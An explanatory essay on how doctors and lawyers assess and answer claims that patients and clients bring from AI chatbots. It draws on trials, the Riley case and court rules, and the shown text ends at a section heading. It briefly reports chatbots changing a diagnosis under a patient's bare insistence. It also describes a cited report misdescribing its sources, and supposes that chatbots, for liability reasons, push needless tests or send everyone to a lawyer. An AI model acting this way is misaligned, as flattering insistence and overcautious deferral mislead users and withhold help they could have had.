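Whether access did more good than harm depends on how many of the patients who went without a prescription needed one, and nobody measured that. Of 1,000 visits with access, about 46 ended without a prescription that the patient would otherwise have had. As a rough illustration, suppose an unnecessary prescription does £5 worth of harm in money and side effects, and going without a necessary one does £100 worth. If two of the 46 patients needed the medicine, the group gains £220 and loses £200. If three did, it gains £215 and loses £300. Needless antibiotics also harm other people by breeding resistant bacteria. Counting that harm might raise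 the £5 to £20, and then up to seven of the 46 could have needed their medicine before the change did more harm than good.

The spending figures don't settle it either. Patients with access spent slightly less on medicines and apparently slightly more on tests, and their total spending hardly changed. Fewer of them came back within two weeks, perhaps because the first visit had dealt with the problem, or perhaps because they went to another hospital, which these records wouldn't show.

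Patients with access seem to have liked their visits less. In a survey, 83.3% were very satisfied, compared with about 86% of the others, a gap that could be chance. They were also less likely to call communication very smooth, and 84.5% intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with 90%. These figures are weak because only 13% of patients answered, and those with access answered less often. Patients mostly followed the advice, and the hospital's records show no difference between the groups in whether they bought their medicines or completed their tests.

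The doctors' impressions were different. Those who had seen chatbot users were more likely to say that patients described their symptoms very clearly (24.8% against 19.4%) and that communication went very smoothly (36.7% against 30.6%). With 171 doctors answering, though, these gaps could easily be chance. They too thought patients were less likely to comply.

A doctor may be pleased with such a visit while the patient leaves less confident in her. One possible reason is that a chatbot raises expectations. A patient who has had a thorough, unhurried reply at home may find nine minutes with a specialist disappointing, even if the specialist does what he hoped.

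### Patients who ask, and patients who know

Doctors were responding to patients' requests long before chatbots. Chen and colleagues write that doctors may agree to treatment that isn't medically needed. Part of their evidence is a randomised trial by Kravitz and colleagues (2005) on patients who requested antidepressants advertised to the public.

A drug advertisement and a chatbot influence a doctor in the same way. A company's interest shapes the message, the patient takes it as information about himself, and the doctor hears it as the patient's own wish. The drug company wants to sell a drug, while the AI developer, if the liability explanation is right, wants to avoid blame for one, which creates pressure towards tests. A doctor who has learned to ask "Did you see that on television?" has a reason to ask whether a request for a scan came from a chatbot.

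The other older experiment is closer to what happened in Sichuan. Currie, Lin and Zhang (2011) sent simulated patients to doctors in China to test how a patient's knowledge of antibiotics affects the doctor's behavior. Chen and colleagues report that doctors overprescribed less to knowledgeable patients but were also less courteous to them.

The two experiments suggest that a patient's request can move doctors towards more treatment, and a sign of knowledge can move them towards less. A chatbot gives patients both at once. Neither experiment used AI, though, so they can't show whether "ChatGPT says" carries more weight with doctors than "I read that" or "I'd like".

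### Actors who cite an AI

Researchers can answer that question through experiments with standardised patients, because only the patient's words change. At least three teams have designed such an experiment.

In *AI-assisted decision making*, He and Xia (2023) planned to send one short message to 250 doctors on Chunyu Doctor, a Chinese online consultation service. In the message, a patient says he is a little tired and his chest hurts. The right diagnosis is unstable angina. Some doctors would receive only this message. Others would also read that the service's AI tool had suggested either angina or the much vaguer "cardiovascular disease". Half of the doctors told about the AI would also get a screenshot of the chat.

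The screenshot is most relevant to an expert deciding whether to ask for the transcript. If doctors who see the chat diagnose better than those who only hear its conclusion, asking is worth the time. But each group has only 50 doctors. The researchers expected about 15% of doctors to find angina unaided, and a comparison of two groups this size would reliably detect an increase only if it reached about 40%.

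A companion experiment, *Human-AI collaboration* (He and Xia, 2023), planned for 300 doctors, attributes the same vague diagnosis either to the AI or to another doctor on the service. That would show whether doctors follow a claim because of its content or its source. In another version, the patient adds that many doctors had recommended the tool to him, which tests whether colleagues' approval makes doctors more willing to accept an AI answer.

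In all of these messages the AI's answer is true, since angina is a cardiovascular disease. A doctor who moves from "muscle strain" to "angina" might have been persuaded by a good clue or might have given way to a patient who seemed sure, and the diagnosis would be correct either way. To tell which happened, some patients need to bring a wrong answer. Suppose that a chatbot's "angina" raises the share of doctors who diagnose angina by 25 points. If a chatbot's "acid reflux", from a patient with the same symptoms, also raises the share who diagnose reflux by 25 points, the doctors are following whatever they hear, whereas a rise of only 5 points would mean they are weighing it.

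Miao and Wang (2025), in *The Impact of AI on Professional Decision-Making*, come closest to testing this. Trained actors visit real outpatient clinics for 500 consultations about common conditions such as high blood pressure and osteoporosis, carrying AI suggestions that are either high-quality or "controversial". The actor presents the suggestion before the doctor's first assessment in some visits and after it in others, and doesn't mention AI in the rest. The experiment, which runs until the end of 2026, will measure how closely the doctor's plan matches the AI's. A match with a good suggestion is weak evidence of giving way, but if doctors often adopt the controversial ones, and do so more when they hear them first, that would be strong evidence.

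Burtch (2026), in *Physician Responses to Patient Use of Generative AI for Self-Diagnosis*, registered a comparison of patients who offer no diagnosis, an AI's diagnosis, or the opinion of a friend of a friend, which is a very weak source. If doctors follow the AI's diagnosis no more than the friend's opinion, they are probably responding to the patient's suggestion itself and paying little attention to its source. The study, with between 288 and 960 doctors, also records how long they hesitate before replying. Generative AI plays the patients after the opening message, so the doctors' follow-up questions get consistent answers, but perhaps smoother ones than a person in pain would give.

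### Why a good explanation misleads

Doctors would yield to weak claims less often if those claims sounded weak. A person who is guessing tends to hesitate, hedge or lose track of the argument, and listeners use these signs without noticing. But a language model can write as fluent a case for a wrong answer as for a right one.

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested how AI recommendations affect medical students' choice of medicine. They gave 15 cases each to 257 students in Wuhan, all in their clinical years. For each case, the student divided 100 points among five possible medicines, saw GPT-4o's recommendation, and then divided the points again. Half of the students saw only the recommendation, and half also saw the AI's reasons. The AI was right in about 73% of cases. The students were right on about 62% of a separate set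 of questions that they answered alone.

The explanations raised the points on the correct medicine from 87.4 to 93.7 when the AI was right, and lowered them from 14.3 to 9.4 when it was wrong. They did more good than harm overall because the AI was right much more often than wrong.

The researchers inferred how accurate each student took the AI to be from how far the student moved. When the advice came with an explanation, students treated correct advice as if it came from a source that is right 88.2% of the time, although the AI's true accuracy was 73%. An overestimate of that size would make a student too confident in the recommendation. Suppose a student gives one medicine a 30% chance before the AI recommends it. If the AI is right 73% of the time and its errors fall evenly on the other four options, the recommendation has a likelihood ratio of about 11, and the student should move to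 82%. At 88.2% accuracy the ratio is about 30, and the student moves to 93%.

The 88.2% is less damning than it first appears, for two reasons. Students who saw correct advice without any reasons already treated it as 83.9% accurate, so the explanation added only about 4 points. And someone who can recognise a good answer ought to trust correct advice more than the average piece of advice.

The students' response to wrong advice is better evidence of a problem. A discerning student would trust wrong advice less than the average piece of advice. Students treated wrong advice as 79.2% accurate when it came with an explanation and 75.8% accurate when it didn't, compared with averages of about 86% and 82% across right and wrong advice.

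The students who lost most had started out right. When the AI then recommended the wrong medicine, they ended with 35.7 points on the correct one if they saw only the recommendation, and 21.3 if they also saw the reasons. A doctor is in the same position after correctly diagnosing a pulled muscle and then reading three well-organised paragraphs on why it might be something else.

Showing the AI's uncertainty did not help either. Among students who saw advice such as "70% B, 30% A", the explanations did more damage when the AI was wrong, a loss of 6.6 points compared with 3.1 when the AI named a single medicine. Khanna and colleagues suggest that a good story makes the stated doubt easy to forget. People may likewise forget a chatbot's "I can't be certain" when a page of reasons follows it.

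Patients may give way to an AI before they see a doctor. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles in photographs. A correct AI verdict with an explanation in plain prose raised their accuracy by 13.4 points, and a wrong one lowered it by 21.1. Without an explanation, a correct verdict raised accuracy by 8.6 points and a wrong one lowered it by 14.6. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a Columbia DBMI article on the study, lead author Orson Xu says that a well-written explanation makes an answer seem sounder, though it is no more likely to be right. A patient who arrives with such an explanation can give reasons for his belief, but his confidence is no guide to whether it is correct.

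Practising doctors did better in the same research. When Xu and colleagues asked 153 primary care doctors to diagnose skin diseases from photographs, wrong AI advice barely changed their accuracy, whatever explanation came with it. In Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu explains that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a non-expert may use the explanation to form an opinion.

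That is only partly reassuring, because the doctors named the right disease just 11.5% of the time without AI, so bad advice couldn't lower their accuracy much. In a fairer comparison, on the same photographs, medical students were more likely than the doctors to be right when the AI was right and wrong when it was wrong, which does suggest that experience helps. When experts start from such low accuracy, giving way can also be good for the patient. With AI advice the doctors' accuracy rose by 21.5 points, to about 33%, and those who ignored it would have done much worse.

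The order also seemed to matter. The share of doctors who were right only when the AI was right was 19 points higher when they saw its answer and written explanation before forming a view. The experiment split 153 doctors between eight versions, so the difference amounts to three or four people and could easily be due to chance, but its direction fits what Xu and colleagues found among the public. This is relevant to AI-sourced claims because patients who begin an appointment by reading out the chatbot's verdict give it to the doctor before the doctor has formed a view.

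### Signs that an expert is yielding

A doctor cannot learn from any experiment which of the two she has just done, but she can ask herself some questions, preferably before she signs the form.

| Question | If she has been persuaded | If she is giving way |
|---|---|---|
| What do I know now that I didn't know when he sat down? | A fact, such as a sister with the disease, or a mistake in her own reasoning | That he is sure, or that the answer was long and well written |
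| Has my estimate moved? | Yes, and the plan moved with it | Only the plan has moved |
| Would I do this for someone with the same symptoms who hadn't asked an AI? | Yes | Only for people who ask |
| Would I have agreed if the chatbot had argued just as well for something else? | No, and she can say where that argument would have failed | Probably |
| What reason will I put in the notes? | A finding or a risk | "Patient request" |

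Asking the first question identifies most cases. In the sycophancy experiments, a simulated patient could change a chatbot's diagnosis by insisting, without reporting any new symptoms. A real patient may put the same pressure on his doctor. If he has only become more insistent since she gave her first opinion, she has no more reason to order the scan than she had then.

A doctor can be right to order a test even if her estimate hasn't changed. For the tired, bloated woman, her doctor's initial 2% estimate of coeliac disease was already enough to justify a blood test. A doctor may also order a test because a system with a good record keeps disagreeing with her and she can't say why. She gives way only if the test isn't worth doing on her own figures and she has no reason to think those figures are wrong.

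Asking the third question can show the doctor that she has been unfair to other patients. If the blood test is worthwhile at 2%, then a woman with the same symptoms who never mentioned ChatGPT should have had it too. A doctor who orders the test only when a patient brings a printout may be right to test each of those patients but wrong not to test others with the same symptoms. The testing results in the Sichuan experiment fit this pattern if the extra tests were useful. If they were useless, the patients who didn't get them were better off.

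The fourth question is the hardest to answer honestly, because a doctor who has read a persuasive explanation can't easily ignore it. She can imitate the better half of the skin experiment by writing down a diagnosis and a rough percentage before she looks at the phone. If her number then moves from 5% to 40%, she can find the sentence that moved it and check whether it is about this patient. An account of how lung clots form, for example, is true of every patient with a lung clot, so it isn't evidence that this man has one.

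A surgery can also count the coeliac tests its doctors order mainly because a patient's AI answer suggested it, and how many of them find the disease. At the prices assumed earlier, testing is worth the money when at least 1.3% of the people tested have the disease. If 2 of the first 80 tests find it, the rate is 2.5%, and the doctors were right to order the tests even if they felt pushed at the time. If none of the 80 finds it, they have learned very little, because that would happen about a third of the time even if the true rate were 1.3%. They would need roughly 230 tests without a case to be fairly confident that the rate was below 1.3% and that they had been giving way too easily.

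## Answering the person who brought the claim

A doctor who has settled on an estimate and a plan still has to explain them to a patient who may have read a different answer the night before. A patient who leaves unconvinced may not follow even a good plan.

### The steps of a reply

Suppose a man wants to stop his statin because his thighs ache. His doctor has read his conversation with ChatGPT and looked up the trial it cited. She thinks the statin may be the cause, but he also joined a gym in March, which he didn't mention to ChatGPT.

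She can start with what worries him, because he would have the pain and the fear of the tablets even without chatbots. Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues (2026), in *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making*, advise clinicians to ask what the patient found convincing or worrying in the AI's answer. Asking this helps her separate the quality of the answer from his reason for seeking one. She would need to talk differently with a man whose brother had a serious muscle disease than with a man who dislikes taking pills.

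Then she restates the claim and asks whether she has understood it: "You think the statin is causing the ache, and you'd like to stop taking it." He may reply that he only wants a lower dose, so they don't need to argue about stopping.

Next the doctor tells the patient which parts of his claim are right. Statins can cause muscle pain, and if she opens with the mistake, he may think she also doubts that he is in pain. Emily Kirkpatrick, the Adelaide clinician, suggests in InSight+ telling patients that AI "can be a really useful starting point", which credits the effort without endorsing the diagnosis. But a patient who hears only praise may take it for agreement, so the doctor should also say which part she agrees with.

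An expert who disputes an AI's claim should say specifically what the AI got wrong or didn't know. Often it made no mistake and only lacked a fact. Telling someone "ChatGPT gets things wrong" gives him no reason to doubt this answer, because it applies equally to right and wrong ones. "It didn't know you joined a gym in March" is about his case, and he can test it by adding the gym to the chat. For the same reason, telling a patient that a chatbot can't examine him helps only if the doctor also tells him what her own examination found.

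She should also say what would change her mind. She might tell him, "If the ache goes when you pause the tablets and comes back when you restart, I'll blame the statin," so he knows her view depends on evidence he can observe. If she can't think of anything that would change her mind, she may be dismissing the claim. She can also ask what would change his mind, and his answer is often the most useful thing she learns in the appointment.

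Finally, the doctor and patient agree on what happens next. For anything still unresolved, Di Palma and colleagues recommend specifying what the response will be, who is responsible for it, and which date or change in symptoms will prompt a review. "See how you get on" includes none of these details. They also recommend *teach-back*, in which the patient describes the plan and the reason for it in his own words. This is meant to test the doctor's explanation, so she might say, "I've thrown a lot at you. What will you tell your wife we decided?"

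### Four short replies

A claim that is right needs the shortest reply. Suppose a woman who takes the statin simvastatin says that, according to a chatbot, she shouldn't take it with the antibiotic clarithromycin, which her doctor has just prescribed. The doctor could say:

> "You're right, and I should have caught it. That antibiotic can raise the level of your statin and damage your muscles. I'll change it now. Did it mention anything else about your tablets? If your legs start to hurt or your urine turns dark, ring us the same day."

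When a doctor answers a patient's warning with "I was just about to check that", the patient learns that she won't get credit, and she may keep the next warning to herself. Lu and Schulz quote a cardiologist who likes it when patients tell him something he doesn't know. He leaves the room, reads about it, and sometimes uses it in his work.

The man with the aching thighs is half right:

> "Your thighs have hurt since March and you think it's the statin. ChatGPT was right that it could be, but it hadn't been told that you started at the gym the same month. Let's pause the tablets for four weeks while you carry on with the gym. If the ache goes, and comes back when you restart them, I'll agree it's the statin and we'll try another. I'll ring you on the 14th. The tablets do lower your risk of a heart attack, so let's not stop for good until we know."

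A reply to a wrong claim can have the same shape. Suppose the tenant who thinks his eviction notice is too short typed the wrong date into ChatGPT. His lawyer might say:

> "You want to keep the flat, and you think the notice is too short. ChatGPT was right that the rule is two months. But you told it the notice came on 10 March, and it's dated 1 March. You have to leave by 4 May, so the notice is just long enough. If it reached you after 4 March, I'd change my mind, so it would help to find the envelope. Either way, we have to reply by Friday, and I want to check what happened to your deposit."

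The hardest reply is to a claim that nobody can check. A man says that, according to a chatbot, he is always tired because of a virus he had five years ago:

> "It might be. Some people do stay tired after an infection. But no test I can do now would show whether that virus is the reason, so I can't tell you yes or no, and the chatbot can't either. I can look for causes we know how to treat, like anaemia or a slow thyroid. If those tests are clear, I'd treat the tiredness the same way whether or not the virus started it. Come back in three weeks, or sooner if you lose weight or get fevers."

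This reply doesn't treat a claim the doctor can't check as false. It also moves the conversation from a question without an answer to one that affects the patient's treatment. If the virus did matter to the treatment, the doctor would have to say so and explain which treatment she would choose given the uncertainty.

Each of these takes less than a minute to say. Finding the facts that go into them takes longer.

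### Which steps researchers have tested

Nobody appears to have run a trial of any of these steps. The evidence behind them varies a good deal.

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Acknowledge the concern | A survey in which patients whose effort the doctor recognised were more satisfied |
| Restate the claim | Clinicians' descriptions of asking questions before they correct anything |
| Keep what is right | Advice only |
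| Name the specific error or missing fact | Clinicians' descriptions of correcting patients, but no comparison of specific with general corrections |
| Say what would change the expert's mind | An argument, with no study behind it |
| Agree on what happens next | Advice only |

*Provider-patient dialogue about Internet health information* (Bylund, Gueguen and colleagues, 2007) reports a survey of 770 people recruited from health message boards. Each was asked about a recent conversation with a doctor or other provider about something they had found online. People whose provider had validated their effort were more satisfied and less worried afterwards. Satisfaction was also higher when the provider took the information seriously, but ratings were lower when the provider disagreed with it. Bylund and colleagues suggest that recognising the effort and considering the information may soften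 the effect of disagreeing.

That is plausible, but the survey can't show it. Patients who raised their findings tactfully were more likely to have their effort recognised, so part of the link may arise because friendly patients have more pleasant visits anyway. Satisfaction is also a poor measure of how well a doctor answered a mistaken claim, since patients would probably have been satisfied with a doctor who simply agreed.

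Lu and Schulz describe a study in which Caiata-Zufferey and Schulz interviewed 17 doctors in Switzerland about information patients brought to them. The doctors went through the information with some patients and cut others short. They were warier when the patient or a relative seemed poorly educated, or when the information was of low quality. They became defensive with patients who showed no respect for their expertise or wouldn't consider their suggestions. One gynaecologist tells patients that on the web "you find everything and its opposite", so they should forget it all and listen to him. A urologist admitted telling a few patients "Time is up!" after repeating himself three times, and two of them left angry.

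A person's education was always a doubtful reason to take their information more seriously, and it is a worse one now that anyone can bring a well-written page. A careful reply matters most for patients who resist suggestions.

A study of 21 recorded consultations about breast cancer comes closer to showing what a good reply does. The oncologists acknowledged the internet as a useful tool, helped patients find reliable sites, explained what they had read, and admitted when they didn't know something. According to *How Physicians Tackle Internet-Misinformed Patients* (2023), the plan for a later interview study, this encouraged patients to voice their concerns and keep asking questions. But the researchers didn't observe whether anyone's beliefs changed. The plan expresses doubt that listening and sharing decisions will be enough for misinformed patients, because some may notice only evidence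 that supports what they already think.

Carma Bylund, who led the 2007 survey, and the oncologist Skyler Johnson later interviewed 21 cancer clinicians. Healio's *Communication strategies can help clinicians address cancer-related misinformation* (2023) reports that the clinicians described trying to understand the misinformation, correcting it, advising patients about future searches, and protecting their relationship with the patient. Bylund and Johnson didn't test which of these works. The clinicians had volunteered to talk about communication for up to an hour, and Bylund says their accounts probably show "physicians on their best days".

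The clinicians disagreed most about future searches. Some told patients to stay off the internet, some urged caution, and some encouraged searching and recommended sites. Telling patients to stay off chatbots is probably unrealistic, since they will be home with the same phone that evening. Bylund would like doctors to give advice about searching before patients ever go online, as "an information prescription". A doctor who has just found out what the statin patient left out of his chat can tell him what to include next time, and the advice will mean more because the patient has seen the difference the omission made.

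Time is the main objection to all this. Johnson says that after spending 30 to 45 minutes on a patient's diagnosis and treatment, it is very difficult to sit back down and talk about online misinformation. The American Academy of Family Physicians gives advice nearly opposite to Di Palma and colleagues': state the facts briefly, perhaps share a review article, and move on. It suggests that patients who aren't satisfied probably want a debate, which is beyond the scope of the visit. Without a trial comparing the two approaches, the sensible choice depends on what the patient will do next. A brief correction is enough for someone who is wrong about vitamin C, but not for someone about to refuse cancer treatment, who may look just like a patient who wants a debate.

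### Facts, values and distrust

When the patient still disagrees after a clear explanation, the doctor needs to know what the disagreement is about. Di Palma and colleagues say it may concern facts, values, the use of the patient's data, distrust of automation, or whether the patient can have care without AI, and they warn that each calls for a different response. They wrote this list largely with the hospital's own AI systems in mind, whereas a patient who brings an AI answer is more likely to distrust the doctor, or medicine generally, than the AI.

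The doctor asks the man taking the statin, "Suppose we both knew for certain that the tablets weren't causing the ache. Would you want to keep taking them?" His answer is a fairly good guide to whether the disagreement comes from facts, values or distrust.

If he says "Yes, of course," they disagree about a fact. More evidence can settle it, and pausing the tablets will provide some.

If he says "No, I don't want to take a pill every day for the rest of my life," he and his doctor disagree about values, and more evidence about muscle pain won't help. He needs to know what he would be giving up. Suppose the statin lowers his chance of a heart attack over ten years from 10% to 7.5%. Of 1,000 men like him, 25 would avoid a heart attack by taking it, and 975 would take it for ten years without that benefit. He and his doctor can agree on these numbers and still choose differently. Once he understands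 them, the choice is his, and she should stop correcting him. If she keeps arguing about muscle pain, he may start defending a claim he doesn't care about.

If he says "I'm not sure I'd believe it. You lot get paid for prescribing these," more facts from her will do little, because he distrusts her. She can point him to sources that don't depend on her word, such as the trial itself, a pharmacist, or another doctor he chooses. She should also answer the accusation and, if her practice does earn money from prescribing, admit it.

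Distrust may be part of why he asked an AI. Landrum and colleagues (2026) found that people generally see AI health advice as competent but give licensed clinicians more credibility, and that people sceptical of medical authority may rate AI guidance more favourably. Robert Shpiner, the UCLA physician, writes in Patient Care Online that correcting the answer doesn't address why the patient turned to a chatbot first. If he did so because nobody had listened to him, another correction could confirm his belief that nobody listens.

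People also give factual reasons for a refusal that comes from fear, since "the trial shows it's dangerous" is easier to say than "I'm frightened". The doctor can suspect this when she answers one objection and the patient immediately raises another, or when he can't name any result that would change his mind. She could then ask what the treatment would be like for him before looking up another paper.

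### When a doctor and an AI disagree in front of the patient

A doctor who disagrees with an AI answer may also worry about losing the patient's trust. The most direct evidence comes from *When AI Disagrees* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Penn State University researchers in which 135 people took part in an online stress-management session with a doctor played by a language model. At the end, the doctor offered to ask an AI assistant for a second opinion, which either agreed or disagreed with the doctor's recommendation. The recommendation was cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking treatment, according to Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors*.

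When the assistant agreed, participants found the recommendation more credible but thought the doctor was lazier. When it disagreed, they saw more medical uncertainty, which lowered their trust. These effects appeared when participants saw Dr. Alex as more human-like, which more than half did.

The university's press release says that disagreement made the doctor seem lazy. The release is probably wrong, because the paper's abstract and an earlier conference paper on the same experiment, *Does Consulting AI for a Second Opinion Undermine Patients' Trust* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), both link laziness to agreement. Their version also makes more sense, since a doctor who asks an AI and then repeats its answer can look as if the AI did the work. The conference paper adds that disagreement made the doctor seem to have less professional autonomy.

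The researchers' advice on handling disagreement goes beyond what they tested. In the release, Chen suggests that a doctor can raise a disagreement implicitly, by saying that one of her tools has highlighted a few points worth exploring. Her co-author S. Shyam Sundar suggests drawing extra attention to the disagreement and explaining it, for example by saying that the AI's data came mostly from white, Western patients and this patient is neither. Sundar's approach is much better suited to a patient who brings his own AI answer, because he already knows about the disagreement. It also fits Di Palma and colleagues' requirement that patients be able to tell whether an AI influenced the recommendation.

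The experiment is only a loose guide to what happens when a patient brings a claim from an AI. Dr. Alex wasn't a person, the session was about everyday stress, and the doctor chose to consult the AI. A patient might think his doctor lazy if she typed his question into ChatGPT and read out the reply, but he has no obvious reason to think so if she disagrees with an answer he got from ChatGPT himself.

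Some loss of trust may also be deserved. If a system with a good record disagrees with the doctor, the answer is less certain than she made it sound, and the patient is right to trust her slightly less. She should aim for him to trust her about as much as the evidence warrants, which sometimes means saying "I'm about 70% sure".

An expert shouldn't count on an AI's agreement to win over the person who brought the claim. In *Is AI Agreement Reassuring?*, 415 people read an online profile of a doctor whose diagnoses matched those of either AI systems or human experts 90% of the time. Neither version significantly changed how credible people found the doctor or whether they meant to book an appointment. Among people with little or moderate faith in machines, the AI version made the doctor seem less competent and less trustworthy.

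### Joe Riley

Joe Riley was a leukaemia patient whose AI report misdescribed the research it cited. Several people responded correctly to his claim, but none of them changed his mind. His son Ben, who writes a newsletter about AI and human thinking, told the story in *The role of AI in the death of my father*. The Star's *He warned about the dangers of AI*, a reprint of a 2026 New York Times report, adds interviews with the doctors.

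Riley earned a doctorate in neuroscience in 1977, joined Stony Brook University in New York State and published around 50 research articles. Around 1983 he fell ill and never worked again. Doctors couldn't find the cause. He stayed curious, especially about technology, and in his seventies he asked AI tools about his mortgage, baseball and his own research projects. He knew not to trust them blindly, and he often read the papers they cited.

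In 2024 doctors diagnosed Riley with lung cancer, kidney disease and chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a cancer of the white blood cells that often grows slowly. That August his oncologist in Seattle, Eddie Marzbani, told him it was time to treat the leukaemia. The recommended drugs, venetoclax and obinutuzumab, can lengthen life and reduce suffering. Riley wanted to think about it. By their next appointment he was convinced that he had Richter's transformation, a rare complication in which the leukaemia turns into a much more aggressive cancer, and that the treatment would make it worse. Marzbani found no sign of Richter's transformation in his symptoms, blood tests or CT scans.

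Riley told his family that treatment wasn't urgent. In the summer of 2025 Ben found a note by Marzbani in his father's online medical record: "I was clear the window of treatment may close the longer he postpones." He also saw that his father had sent Marzbani a report from Perplexity, an AI search engine that cites its sources.

Ben phoned in July and asked his father to let Marzbani speak to the family. Riley refused. Ben shouted that the report could be "riddled with hallucinations" and hung up. Riley then texted him one of the papers the report cited and wrote, "Here is the 'hallucination'".

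That exchange shows the weakness of attacking the source. Ben had criticised AI in general, so his father could answer him by producing a real paper. The problem was that the report's account didn't match the paper. David Bond, an expert on Richter's in Ohio whose research the report cited, told the Times that he couldn't recognise its summary of his work. The report also cited studies that he thought "only peripherally related to the topic", and some of its percentages seemed to be made up.

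Ben had emailed Bond and another of the cited researchers, and both replied within hours that his father should follow his oncologist's advice. This time Ben could point to a specific error, and the researchers themselves backed him up. He passed it all on, and writes that his father didn't respond. His father started treatment only months later, when his health was failing, and after a few infusions he was so frail that he asked for a break. He died shortly before Christmas 2025, with the leukaemia listed among the causes of death.

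Ben writes, "I don't think AI killed my father." He thinks his father, who feared spending time in hospitals, might have found other research to support a refusal. The Times report also describes decades of illness that left Riley sceptical of medicine. If that is right, the facts were only part of the disagreement, and it isn't surprising that correcting them failed. Ben could tell his father that three doctors agreed, but that carries less weight with a man who distrusts doctors. The news also came from a son who had shouted at him earlier. A visit to Bond, or to another specialist of Riley's own choosing, might have gone differently.

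Marzbani knew less than this account makes it seem. The Times reports that he didn't know Riley was routinely asking several AI tools about his cancer. He received the Perplexity report, but apparently not until the summer of 2025, most of a year after he first recommended treatment. Neither account records whether he asked where the idea of Richter's came from, or what he said about the report. He may have done everything a good reply requires. What follows is inference about what a doctor in his position could do, and some of it is easy to see only in hindsight.

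The doctor could first have asked about Riley's source at the appointment where he arrived certain of a rare diagnosis. A patient who names an uncommon complication, has no signs of it, and has a theory about how it interacts with a particular drug has almost certainly been reading. Asking "Where did you come across that?" might have brought out the AI research months earlier, before Riley had defended it to his family. The doctor could then have looked at the cited papers with Riley, who read papers himself and might have taken that better than reassurance.

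The doctor could also have asked Riley what would convince him that he didn't have Richter's, which doctors usually confirm with a biopsy. Even with no sign of the disease, a biopsy might be justified when a patient is refusing treatment because of the claim, since a negative result could change his mind. The rule for deciding when to check a claim leaves this out, because it counts only the benefit of finding that the claim is true. Suppose going untreated would harm Riley as much as losing £100,000, and a negative biopsy had a one in ten chance of persuading him to start. The biopsy would be worth £10,000 even if he certainly didn't have Richter's. If he said beforehand that he wouldn't believe the result, the biopsy would be worth nothing as a way to persuade him, and the doctor would have learned that the disagreement wasn't about Richter's.

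The doctor could also have agreed with Riley on a point at which to start treatment. Riley eventually accepted treatment when he felt ill enough. Although he wouldn't start in August 2024, he might have agreed to start once his white cell count or weight crossed a threshold that he and Marzbani had chosen together. He could have kept to that plan without admitting he was wrong about Richter's. He could still have refused then, but he would have faced the decision while he was strong enough for the treatment.

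## What each party owes the others, and the rules institutions have made

It isn't clear that anyone broke a rule when Joe Riley's AI report reached his oncologist so late. Regulators and courts have only begun to decide whether someone like Riley should mention his AI research sooner, and what his doctor and the report's maker owe him.

| Who | Proposed duty | Reason for it | Strongest objection |
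|---|---|---|---|
| The layperson | Say that an AI was involved and show the relevant part of the conversation | The expert can see what the system knew, and can correct advice the person didn't think to mention | Admitting it may cost the person credibility |
| The expert | Answer the claim itself, with reasons, and say how sure she is | The person can test her reasons or take them to someone else | The time comes out of other people's appointments |
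| The developer | Make answers traceable and state what they rest on | Neither of the others can see how the system reached its answer | A list of sources can make a wrong answer look checked |

### Whether people should have to say they used AI

Laypeople have some reason to think that disclosing their AI use will count against them. Cancer patients in Antalya hid their chatbot use because they expected their doctors to belittle them. On a Chinese forum for people with lymphoma, a member repeatedly warned others never to confront a doctor with an AI's answers. *Catch the Patient, Not the AI* (He, 2026) calls this "strategic concealment", in which people learn to research with AI and not mention it to the doctor.

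Some loss of credibility is fair when a layperson says that a claim came from an AI. If a tenant says that, according to ChatGPT, her landlord broke the lease by cutting off the heating, the judge has a good reason to read the lease herself. But if the judge also starts to doubt that the flat was cold, she is penalizing the tenant for disclosing that she used ChatGPT, and a tenant who hid it would have avoided the penalty.

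A duty to disclose AI use also tends to stop working when it punishes people for being honest. The curl team found that reporters quickly learned to deny using AI. Software can't reliably identify the AI use that people hide. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (November 2026) describes an AI detector that flagged from 10% to 98% of the same set of court complaints as AI-written, depending on its settings.

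The Provincial Court of British Columbia's *Guidance on using AI to prepare for court* (2026) tells lawyers and litigants to answer truthfully if a judge asks whether or how they used AI, but doesn't ask them to volunteer this information. The court adds that AI tools may help some people with disabilities prepare, and that mandatory disclosure could force them to reveal more about themselves than they want to. Other Canadian courts do require parties to disclose AI use.

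The milder rule seems fairer because the expert asks first and can ask everyone, but it fails if she never asks. Some things shouldn't wait for a question, though. A patient who has stopped taking his tablets on a chatbot's advice should tell his doctor that he has stopped, which she needs to know more urgently than whose idea it was.

### What developers could state

National Magazine's *The missing defendant in Canada's fictitious case law crisis* (2026) objects that courts have penalised lawyers and litigants for citing invented cases but have not questioned the companies whose products invent them. Those companies mostly rely on a line at the bottom of the screen saying that AI can make mistakes. The line appears under right and wrong answers alike, so it can't help anyone tell them apart.

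A useful statement would be about the specific answer, such as "I haven't looked this case up" or "You didn't tell me when the notice arrived." Developers can't always make legal answers traceable on their own. Most public chatbots don't search a legal database, according to the same article, because they have no access to one or because the databases block them. The owners of those databases therefore have some say in this.

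Traceable sources also protect readers less than they seem to. Riley's report cited real papers but misdescribed them, and he used one of those papers to answer his son. A link to the exact passage would be better than a link to the paper, because readers could compare the report's sentence with the one it cites. But Riley still couldn't tell from the link whether the passage applied to him.

The insurer Nippon Life is suing OpenAI over a litigant's use of ChatGPT, accusing the company of inducing her to breach a settlement agreement and of helping her abuse the courts. Best Law Firms' *Chatbots Open a Legal Can of Worms Over Liability, Ethics and Procedure* quotes OpenAI's reply that ChatGPT is a "general purpose tool" and can't practise law. That may be a good answer to the charge of acting as a lawyer, but it has no bearing on whether the tool should say when it hasn't checked a citation.

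Making developers pay for wrong answers could make chatbots less useful. If Chen and colleagues are right that fear of lawsuits tilts medical chatbots towards recommending tests, legal chatbots could similarly end up telling everyone to see a lawyer, which doesn't help people who are asking a chatbot because they can't afford a lawyer.

### Rules for doctors

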